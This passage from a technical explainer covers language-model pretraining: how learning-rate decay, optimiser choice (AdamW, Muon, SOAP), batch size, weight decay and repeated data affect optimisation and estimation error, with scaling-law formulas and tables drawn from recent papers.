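Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that learning rate decay causes the higher curvature. Large steps are unstable where the loss curves sharply, so they keep a model out of such regions. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, so reducing the learning rate to a tenth allows curvature ten times as high. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this for language models, although several studies suggest it. Their explanation is compatible with Springer and colleagues' results for small models,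 because although every run ended at a learning rate of zero, the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

The learning rate in fine-tuning matters too. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Models fine-tuned at lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities.

If curvature is the cause, a developer can reduce the damage without shortening the run. Watts and colleagues found that the best length for the final learning-rate decay depends on whether the model will be fine-tuned. Their 60-million-parameter model had the lowest pretraining loss when the decay covered the last 20% of training. After fine-tuning on computer code, it did best with a decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried.

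They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that lowers the loss at nearby parameter settings as well as at the current one. Fine-tuning to the same loss on code raised the pretraining loss of a normally trained 60-million-parameter model by about 0.5, but that of a model trained with SAM by only about 0.1. Models trained with SAM also forgot less than normally trained models with the same pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM did not help merely by slowing training down, though it often gave a slightly higher pretraining loss.

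SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, so Watts and colleagues also tried applying it only at the end of a long run. They took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, once with SAM and once with the usual method. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version had lost 31% less of its performance on general tests. When they stored the parameters with only four bits each to save memory, it lost 40% less. The extra tokens were little more than 1% of the pretraining data, so for this small model, changing how training ended took much less computation than repeating the run with a different length would have.

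## How much of a large model's remaining loss is optimisation error?

Nobody has directly measured how much of a large model's remaining loss is optimisation error. In Epoch AI's refitted formula, the data term, which combines estimation and optimisation error, contributes 0.075 nats per token to Chinchilla's predicted loss of about 1.97 (nats are the units of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). Experiments on smaller models suggest that switching from AdamW, the usual optimiser, to a better one would remove roughly 3% to 12% of the data term without any extra text, and an ideal optimiser might remove much more.

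### Why one pass merges the two errors

One-pass training never computes the empirical minimiser, and each step on new text follows, on average, the gradient of the population risk. At a fixed batch size, more steps also mean more text, so a longer run reduces both optimisation error and statistical error, and its loss curve does not separate them.

Comparing two optimisers solves part of the problem. If A and B train the same network design on the same text, the exact minimiser is the same for both and its risk cancels:

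$$R(\tilde f_A) - R(\tilde f_B) = \text{optimisation error}_A - \text{optimisation error}_B$$

Any difference in population risk is then a difference in optimisation error. The comparison does not show how large either error is, or even whether it is positive or negative, because both errors are negative if the exact minimiser overfits badly.

### Separating the errors in linear models

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, study a problem simple enough to separate the terms. The inputs have infinitely many features, and the variance of feature i is $i^{-a}$, with a > 1. The outputs are a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². The model receives only M random mixtures of the features and has one parameter for each. SGD passes once through N examples, starting with step size γ and halving it at regular intervals. Up to constant factors,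 the average population risk is

$$\sigma^2 + \underbrace{M^{-(a-1)}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(\gamma N')^{-(a-1)/a}}_{\text{signal not yet learned}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{\min\{M,\,(\gamma N')^{1/a}\}}{N'}}_{\text{noise fitted}}$$

where $N' = N/\log_2 N$.

By the end of the run, SGD has learned the directions in which the inputs vary most, about $k = (\gamma N')^{1/a}$ of them. The signal in the remaining directions makes up the third term. Each learned direction also adds about σ²/N′ of fitted noise. SGD barely moves in the others, so increasing M beyond k adds almost no noise. Bottou and Bousquet's bound counts all the parameters, so it predicts that the statistical error keeps growing with model size.

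Lin and colleagues say the noise term is of strictly lower order than the other terms, and therefore nearly unobservable. Their formula supports this when M is well below k. For larger models, the ratio of the noise term to the unlearned signal is γσ², which does not depend on N. The noise may be a small fraction of the data term, but it shrinks at the same rate as the unlearned signal, so fitting a scaling law cannot separate them.

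The exact minimiser is easy to analyse here, so we can also calculate the classical optimisation error. The table assumes a = 2, σ² = 1, γ = 0.1 and 280 million examples, and sets all unknown constants to 1.

| Parameters M | Signal not yet learned | Noise fitted | Estimation error of exact minimiser | Optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | +0.0011 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | +0.0007 |
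| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0036 | −0.0025 |

SGD has the same excess risk over the best model at each size, but the optimisation error becomes negative for the largest model because its exact minimiser fits so much noise. Where the sign changes depends on the constants. At Chinchilla's ratio of one parameter to 20 tokens, a linear model's optimisation error would be far below zero. For large models, estimating how much better another optimiser could do with the same data is therefore more useful than comparing the model with an exact minimiser.

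The balance also depends on the task. If more of the signal lies in the strong directions, SGD learns it sooner, and with a fixed initial step size the noise can become the larger part of the data term. Lin and colleagues show that using smaller initial steps in longer runs limits this noise for a range of such tasks.

In simulations with a = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, close to the predicted 0.50 and 0.33. But a good fit to such a law does not show that any of its terms is statistical error. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) derive a law of the same form for gradient methods on a convex quadratic objective, and its last term comes only from the finite number of steps.

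### When gradient noise sets the limit

Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a similar linear model with d parameters and no noise in the outputs. SGD still has noisy gradients, because each example pulls the parameters in a slightly different direction. After r steps with a constant step size, the loss is, up to constants,

$$d^{-\tau_1} + r^{-\sigma_1} + d^{-\tau_2}r^{-\sigma_2} + r^{-\sigma_3}$$

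The first term is the limit set by the model's size. The second is the part of the main features that SGD has not yet learned. The third comes from the random mixing of the features, which spreads a little of the strongest ones over many directions that SGD learns slowly. The last is the effect of gradient noise. The exponents depend on how quickly the feature variances (α) and the true coefficients (β) shrink.

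For α = 0.7 and β = 1.2, the second term falls like $r^{-2}$ and the noise term like $r^{-1.29}$. Between step 1,000 and step 100,000, the second term becomes 10,000 times smaller and the noise term only about 370 times smaller, so noise eventually matters more. The best model size for a computing budget is where two of the terms balance:

| Phase | Terms that balance at the best model size |
|---|---|
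| I | main features and model size |
| II | main features and slow directions |
| III | gradient noise and slow directions |
| IV | gradient noise and either model size or main features |

In Phases I and II, the optimiser has little influence on how fast the best achievable loss falls as the compute budget grows, but in Phases III and IV a less noisy algorithm might change that rate. In Phase I, the developer should train until the loss is close to the limit for the model's size. In Phases II and III, it is always better to use the computation on a larger model than to continue training through the slow directions.

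Both analyses leave out most of what is special about language models. They assume squared-error loss and fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its own features. Lin and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results hold for Adam. Paquette and colleagues found that the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could simulate in a day on one A100 processor, and they take this as a warning about scaling laws fitted to small experiments. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) extends the theory to changing batch sizes and the warmup-stable-decay schedule, but the model is still linear.

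### Changing only the optimiser

AdamW rescales each parameter's step separately, while several newer optimisers treat each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon replaces the update to a weight matrix with a nearby one that has about the same strength in every direction. If the original update is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon makes the two strengths roughly equal, so the model learns faster along the weaker direction. SOAP runs Adam in a rotated set of directions, which it estimates from past gradients.

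The most careful comparison of optimisers is by Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tested eleven on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. For each result, they calculated how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. A speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW would need 40% more text.

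The highest speed-up was 1.4 times, for the smallest model. The speed-up fell to about 1.3 times for models with 300 and 520 million parameters, and to about 1.1 times for the model with 1.2 billion. Muon did best in shorter runs, but SOAP did better with eight or more times the compute-optimal amount of text.

Training and validation losses followed much the same pattern for all the optimisers. This suggests that the better ones learned faster, not that they found solutions with a smaller gap between training and test loss.

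If an optimiser with speed-up s works like having s times as much text, it multiplies the data term by $s^{-\beta}$. With Epoch AI's exponent of 0.366, this gives:

| Speed-up | Reduction in data term | Reduction in Chinchilla's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3% | 0.003 |
| 1.4 | 12% | 0.009 |
| 2.0 | 22% | 0.017 |

Chinchilla has almost 60 times as many parameters as the largest model in the comparison, so applying these speed-ups to it is a long extrapolation. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results to 7 billion parameters at the compute-optimal ratio and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

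Volkova and colleagues build the idea of extra text into the scaling law. They trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, over 250 runs in all, and first fitted a separate Chinchilla formula for each of five optimisers. The estimated unpredictability of text ranged from 1.80 for one optimiser to 2.11 for AdamW, although it cannot depend on the optimiser. Very different combinations of constants fitted the runs almost equally well. They therefore keep the constants fitted for AdamW and give every other optimiser just two factors of its own:

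$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^\alpha} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^\beta}$$

The factor $\rho_D$ is the speed-up in data. A factor $\rho_N$ above 1 would mean that the optimiser achieves a smaller model-size term than AdamW with a model of the same size. AdamW's model-size term would then also contain some optimisation error, because true approximation error is the same for every optimiser. Volkova and colleagues find that $\rho_D$ alone is enough to represent the choice of optimiser when planning how to divide a computing budget.

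### Why claimed speed-ups shrink

Wen and colleagues list earlier papers that claim speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW, including 2 times for Muon. These claims are too high mainly because the earlier comparisons tuned AdamW poorly. Many of them used a recipe from GPT-3 for a model with 100 million parameters. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW about twice as fast, which is as large a speed-up as most of the papers had claimed for their new optimisers.

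Comparing optimisers at the same settings is unfair because their best settings can differ. Lion, which uses only the sign of each update, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) chooses learning rates that give each optimiser updates of the same average size, which takes less compute than full tuning. This removes one source of unfairness, but the best weight decay or batch size may still differ.

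The problem also arose before Muon, with LAMB, an optimiser for very large batches that had reportedly outperformed Adam in training the language model BERT. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports a pretraining loss of 1.277 for a better-tuned Adam and 1.342 for LAMB, both with a batch of 32,768 examples.

Whether the remaining gains must fade with scale is still in dispute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that they persist if the settings are adjusted properly for each model size. The losses in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) also show little fading:

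| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| 350 million | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
| 760 million | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |

SOAP's loss is lower than AdamW's by 0.065 for the smallest model and 0.056 for the largest. But gaps of this size are sensitive to tuning. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035. SOAP also took more than twice as long per step as AdamW on the largest model, so it can need less text to reach a given loss and still take longer to train. Wen and colleagues argue that a good implementation can keep the extra time for such optimisers below 10%.

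Users may not notice a lower loss. A model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 193 billion tokens, averaged 67.15% on ten standard tests when trained with AdamW and 66.98% when trained with Muon.

### Noise that more steps do not remove

Part of the optimisation error comes from gradient noise. Averaging the gradient over a batch of B examples divides the variance of the noise by B, but the parameters still jump around the low point. If the gradient noise of a single example has variance s² in some direction and the learning rate is η, the excess loss in that direction settles at about

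$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4B}$$

on a simple quadratic objective with small steps. The number of steps does not appear in this formula. The developer can reduce the noise by using a larger batch or a lower learning rate, but a low learning rate also slows progress in flat directions.

The following invented example has one steep direction, with curvature 1, and one flat direction, with curvature 0.01. Training starts at the minimum along the steep direction and with an excess loss of 1 along the flat one. In each direction, the variance of the batch's gradient noise equals the curvature.

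| Learning rate | Steps | Excess loss, steep | Excess loss, flat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 3,000 | 0.0263 | 0.0027 | 0.0290 |
| 0.1 throughout | 30,000 | 0.0263 | 0.0003 | 0.0266 |
| 0.01 throughout | 3,000 | 0.0025 | 0.5488 | 0.5513 |
| 0.1 for 2,400 steps, then 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 |

Training ten times as long at the high learning rate hardly reduces the total, but lowering the rate for the last 600 steps cuts it by almost two thirds with no extra data. The drop in loss when the learning rate decays is therefore a sign of optimisation error that had built up earlier in the run.

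Comparing optimisers in the middle of a run is misleading. One may have a higher loss at that point only because its updates are noisier, and learning-rate decay then removes most of the difference. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times during the decay, so they recommend comparing only finished runs.

Batch size also affects the ranking of optimisers. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that AdEMAMix and Mars, two optimisers that smooth out gradient noise, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with their own results to batch size. The benchmark's most thorough tuning used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, where noise is a bigger problem, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000.

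### The critical batch size

With small batches, doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Beyond the critical batch size, larger batches save few further steps and mostly waste data. Slow progress in the flat directions then limits training more than gradient noise does, and an optimiser that corrects for curvature can speed up that progress.

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how far such a correction could go. Their Gauss-Newton method approximates the network as a linear function of its parameters, near their current values, and the loss as a quadratic. It minimises this simpler objective as well as it can, then updates the real network. The method is too cumbersome for normal use, but it gives practical optimisers a target.

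For models with 150 million parameters, AdamW stopped benefiting from larger batches at around 4 million tokens. SOAP and Muon continued to improve up to about 12 million, and Gauss-Newton up to at least 40 million. With extremely large batches, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while SOAP took 292 and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored interactions between layers took 78 steps.

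These savings are only in steps, since 54 steps at 240 million tokens per batch use about 13 billion tokens, while the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size is 3 billion. Abreu and colleagues therefore also trained models on a fixed 3 billion tokens. AdamW reached a loss of 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens but ended above 4.4 with batches of 120 million. Since the model and the amount of text were the same, the extra loss of about 1 nat comes almost entirely from poorer optimisation. With the larger batches, Gauss-Newton reduced the loss to 3.45.

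Up to batches of 4 million tokens, however, Gauss-Newton was no better than SOAP. Gauss-Newton used Muon with small batches to minimise its simpler objective, so Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon with the same small batches as the best result Gauss-Newton could achieve. A different kind of optimiser might still do better with the same text, so we cannot conclude from this experiment that SOAP already removes nearly all the avoidable error at these sizes.

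### Bounding the gap between training and test loss

Another approach is to limit the statistical side. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split the test loss differently from Bottou and Bousquet:

$$\text{test loss} = \text{irreducible loss} + \underbrace{(\text{training loss} - \text{irreducible loss})}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{test loss} - \text{training loss})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

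Their approximation gap includes both the limits of the model and unfinished optimisation. The generalisation gap differs from estimation error. In the polynomial example with fifty points, the exact minimiser had a generalisation gap of 0.22 but an estimation error of 0.11. An untrained network has almost none of this gap, even when its predictions are poor.

The bound depends on how far one can compress the model, because a model that fits into few bits cannot have memorised much noise. With N parameters stored at b bits each and D training tokens, the complexity is about $C = (N/D)\,b\log 2$. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the gap is then at most about

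$$C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss from compression}$$

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The third term is the cost of mixing in a little random guessing, which keeps the model from ever giving a token a probability near zero. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter:

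| Source | Contribution, nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity × loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Mixing in random guesses | 0.47 |
| Compression | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative, unlike the older bounds for networks that can fit random labels. But it is 24 times as large as Chinchilla's whole data term in Epoch AI's formula, so it cannot show whether statistical error makes up most of that term or almost none of it. Finzi and colleagues note that the actual gap is usually very small when language models train for few epochs.

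The bound is more informative about how the gap changes with scale. Finzi and colleagues evaluated it on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They left out the largest model because it did not compress properly. The variation in the loss and the loss added by compression both fell as the models grew. The two largest terms in the bound stayed constant because bits per parameter and the ratio of parameters to tokens were fixed.

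To see whether those terms could also shrink, they estimated how much information a model takes from its training text by adding up, over all training tokens, how far the loss at that point in training exceeded the final loss. The estimate grew roughly like the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models stored less information per parameter. For the Pythia models, this gave a weaker bound than counting bits, but it should give a stronger one somewhere above 20 billion parameters.

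The bound covers only new next tokens in contexts from the training text, not entirely new documents. With the information estimate, it shrinks like $D^{-\beta/2}$ as the amount of training text, $D$, grows. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a better proof might improve the rate to $D^{-\beta}$, which matches the data term in the Chinchilla law. The statistical error could then be part of that term at every scale without changing the shape of the curve, as in Lin and colleagues' linear model.

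## What changes when the training data must be repeated?

When developers run out of new text, they can train on the same text several times. The first few repetitions lower the loss almost as much as new text would, but later ones help less and less, and the model overfits if training continues long enough. In experiments with small models, combining much stronger weight decay with a well-chosen number of epochs gave a clearly lower loss than early stopping alone.

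The need to repeat training data is likely to become more common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year.

### Total examples and unique examples

When data is repeated, the total number of examples seen, T, can differ from the number of unique examples, D, so optimisation error can again be separated from estimation error. Increasing T while keeping D and the model fixed leaves the exact empirical minimiser unchanged, so any change in population risk is a change in optimisation error. Increasing D at a fixed T mainly changes the estimation error.

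A training run with ample computation but little text is also a small-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's sense. For such problems, they recommend optimising precisely and using a smaller or penalised model.

### How much a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens and another for four epochs on 44 billion. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

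To describe longer runs, they replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

$$D' = D + D\,R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and the fitted constant R* is about 15.4. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 epochs of new text, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.6. Training on the same text is never worth more than 16.4 epochs of new text, however many times it is repeated. By the sixteenth epoch, a repeated token adds about 38% as much as a new one, and the value falls quickly after that.

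The formula cannot represent a loss that falls and then rises again. Muennighoff and colleagues saw such rises, for example in models trained for 44 epochs, and their formula predicted far too low a loss for these runs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that the loss eventually rose when the same data was repeated too many times, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

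The figure of four epochs may not apply to every dataset either. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, analyse SGD with a constant, optimally chosen learning rate on a linear regression problem with d parameters and some curvature in every direction. After K epochs on n examples, the excess risk is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{8\lambda_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\log(Kn)}{Kn}\ \ \text{if } K \ll \log n, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{2n}\ \ \text{if } K \gg \log n$$

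Here σ² is the noise in the outputs, tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and λ_min is the smallest curvature. In a short run, the risk depends only on the total Kn, so a repeated example is as good as a new one. In a long run, K drops out of the formula, leaving the estimation error of the exact minimiser, which only new examples can reduce.

The number of useful epochs grows in proportion to log n, so it is about 1.5 times as large for a billion examples as for a million. With a decaying learning rate, the benefit of repetition may instead reach a limit that does not depend on n. In language-model experiments with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, Yan and colleagues found that the useful number of epochs grew in proportion to log n. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula uses the same R* for every dataset size.

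*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) extends Lin and colleagues' linear model from one pass over the data to several, and finds that reusing data improves test performance up to a point.

### A law with separate terms

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula in which T and D appear in different terms:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}$$

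Here h is the sum of three terms, in which a, b, c and the exponents are fitted constants:

- **Undercapacity**, $a/N^\alpha$, falls as the number of parameters N grows. It corresponds to approximation error, since it would remain even with unlimited data and training.
- **Undertraining**, $b/T^\beta$, falls with the total number of examples seen, whether they are new or repeated. It corresponds to optimisation error.
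- **Overfitting**, $c\,N^\gamma/D^\delta$, rises with model size and falls with the number of unique examples. Bryant and Liu describe it as the variation of the empirical minimiser around the best model in the family, which is close to the definition of estimation error.

The factor h/(1+h) keeps the loss between two limits. When h is zero, the loss is E, the unpredictability of the data. When h is very large, the loss approaches $L_0$, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $L_0$ is log 50,257, or about 10.8. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula when h is small, T equals D, and overfitting is negligible.

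The terms of h correspond only loosely to the classical errors. The classical errors add up exactly to the excess risk, whereas these terms add up to h, and the loss rises more slowly as h grows. The undertraining term is always positive, although the true optimisation error can be negative. The overfitting term does not depend on T, although a model fits more noise as training continues. The fitted constants also depend on the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, so a poor optimiser could make any of the terms larger.

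Bryant and Liu's fits show why repetition is necessary to separate the overfitting term from the undertraining term. When they fitted the law to the Chinchilla runs, where T and D are equal, the 95% interval for β ran from 0.11 to 5.11. The overfitting term made up 64% of h at the centre of the data, apparently because it was fitting some of the effect of undertraining. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, most of which repeat their text, the interval was only 0.82 to 1.09.

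### When another epoch stops paying

Suppose a developer has one billion unique tokens and a model with 450 million parameters. With the constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the undercapacity term is 0.090 and the overfitting term is 0.026, however long training lasts.

| Epochs | Undertraining term | h | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.273 | 3.980 |
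| 2 | 0.082 | 0.198 | 3.556 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.159 | 3.312 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.139 | 3.177 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.128 | 3.104 |
| 32 | 0.006 | 0.123 | 3.065 |
| 64 | 0.003 | 0.120 | 3.045 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.116 | 3.022 |

Doubling the number of epochs doubles the computation. Going from one epoch to two lowers the loss by 0.42, but going from 32 to 64 lowers it by only 0.02.

The undertraining term becomes as small as the overfitting term after about seven epochs. A developer who followed the classical rule for large-scale problems would stop there, with a predicted loss about 0.17 above the limit for this model. Stopping then would make sense if computation were scarce, but a developer with computation to spare should continue.

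Another option is to use the extra computation to train a larger model. Making the model 1% larger lowers the undercapacity term but raises the overfitting term, and the net effect is to lower h by about 1% of 0.014. Training for 1% more epochs lowers h by about 1% of β times the undertraining term. These two reductions are equal at around 12 epochs, so extra computation is better used for more epochs before that point and for a slightly larger model after it. Beyond about 700 million parameters, the formula predicts that a larger model would do worse even with unlimited training, because the overfitting term would grow faster than the undercapacity term shrinks.

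Adding new text helps more than repeating the same text. Eight epochs on two billion unique tokens take as much computation as 16 epochs on one billion, but the predicted loss is lower, at 3.023 instead of 3.104. Even unlimited training on the original billion would only match the lower figure. The best number of epochs therefore depends on the price of new data. In an illustration with partly invented constants, Bryant and Liu find that the best plan for a fixed budget uses about three epochs at web-text prices and about 1,250 when experts must label each example.

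These numbers are rough. On the runs used to fit the constants, the formula's typical error was about 13%. For a loss of 3.1, that is an error of 0.4, which is more than the predicted gain from training beyond four epochs. The example is a better guide to how the terms trade off than to the loss of a particular model.

### Tests on nine datasets

Bryant and Liu compared their law with five others on nine sets of training runs. They produced four of these themselves, using different kinds of networks:

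- simple networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST)
- image networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes
- networks that predict the flow of a fluid through a porous material
- small transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories

The other five sets came from published studies of language models. On each set, they fitted the laws twice, once without the runs that used the most computation and once without the runs that used the most unique data, and then used each fitted law to predict the missing runs. Their law had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, typically about two thirds that of the best rival.

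One exception was the MNIST runs with the most data, where the Chinchilla formula had a slightly lower error than Bryant and Liu's (0.124 compared with 0.137, measured in the logarithm of the loss). The other was the TinyStories runs that used the most computation, where Bryant and Liu's formula had an error of 0.183 and Muennighoff and colleagues' had an error of 0.079. This second failure is more serious because Bryant and Liu had called TinyStories the natural setting for testing their multi-epoch terms.

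Four of the five published sets contain only single-epoch runs, so success on them is little evidence that the law handles repetition. The fifth, from Muennighoff and colleagues, includes repeated text, and there the law had lower errors than that team's own formula in both comparisons (0.060 against 0.083, and 0.046 against 0.069). On Bryant and Liu's own four sets, removing the overfitting term reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the law.

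### What the law assumes about stopping

Bryant and Liu define L as the lowest validation loss at any checkpoint, a version of the model saved during the run, because a developer would keep the best checkpoint and discard the later ones. The predicted loss therefore cannot rise with more epochs, so the law can show when further training wastes computation but not when it starts to make the model worse. A developer still needs validation data to find the best checkpoint. However, Bryant and Liu recorded the running minimum only for MNIST. In their other three experiments, they recorded the loss at the end of each run, after the learning rate had decayed.

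Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, model the final loss instead. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if all their text were new. The difference between the real and predicted losses is the cost of repetition, and it grew faster than the number of repetitions. The simplest version of their law treats this growth as linear:

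$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{(KD)^\beta} + P\,(K-1)\,\frac{N}{D}$$

K is the number of epochs and P measures how badly the training method overfits. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the number of epochs after which the final loss begins to rise:

$$K^{1+\beta} = \frac{\beta B\,D^{1-\beta}}{P\,N}$$

With β = 0.366, the value in Epoch AI's refit, ten times as much unique text allows about 2.9 times as many epochs for the same model. Yan and colleagues also conclude that larger datasets tolerate more repetition, although the growth predicted here is faster than logarithmic. A model ten times as large should train for about a fifth as many epochs.

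Lovelace and colleagues tested the most detailed version of their law by following its advice. With 500 million unique tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ operations, each law recommended a different model:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
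| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The larger model with fewer epochs did best, as it did in Lovelace and colleagues' other two tests. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting most extra computation into more epochs rather than more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a choice in Muennighoff and colleagues' analysis.

The laws also differ for very large models trained for one epoch. Lovelace and colleagues' penalty is zero in this case, but Bryant and Liu's overfitting term keeps growing with model size. Bryant and Liu point out that large models can memorise text during the first epoch. They did not see double descent in their experiments, perhaps because keeping the best checkpoint hides it.

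### Regularising instead of stopping

Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularisation could stop the loss from rising. Kim and colleagues tested this by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text with as much computation as was useful. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs made a 300-million-parameter model worse. Larger models hardly helped, even with the best number of epochs for each size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

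They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together until no change to any one of them improved the model.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay was up to about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. The best model size that Bryant and Liu's law predicts may therefore depend on how well the developer regularises the model.

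Kim and colleagues also tried ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The table gives the best loss for each approach. The two lower losses are estimates for unlimited model size, and the one in the last row also assumes an unlimited number of models.

| Approach | Loss | Data the standard approach would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
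| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Most of these gains do not depend on the extrapolation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay was already worth 2.09 times as much data, and an ensemble of five such models was worth 3.75 times as much.

The models in an ensemble train on the same text and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. Averaging can therefore remove only errors that vary between training runs, and some of the overfitting must be of this kind. Ensembles worked best when each model trained for about twice as many epochs as a model meant to be used alone, with half the weight decay. Each model then overfits more, but averaging cancels part of the resulting error.

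An ensemble takes more computation to run than a single model, but a developer can avoid this by training one small model partly on text that the ensemble generates. A single 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 3.32. A model of the same size trained on both the original text and the ensemble's output reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

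In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from weight decay when training on 100 million tokens. Tuning it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. This tuning also removed most of the apparent advantage of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Earlier comparisons had used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which was far too low for the ordinary models.

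Hiding tokens still helped a little when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both the complete text and a copy with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but by only 0.006 for one with 72 million. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it requires extra computation in every step.

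### Whether to stop or regularise

In least squares, Ali and colleagues found that early stopping does almost as well as a penalty on large parameters. The language-model experiments do not show this near-equivalence. Kim and colleagues chose the best number of epochs both with and without strong weight decay, and the loss was still about 0.3 lower with it.

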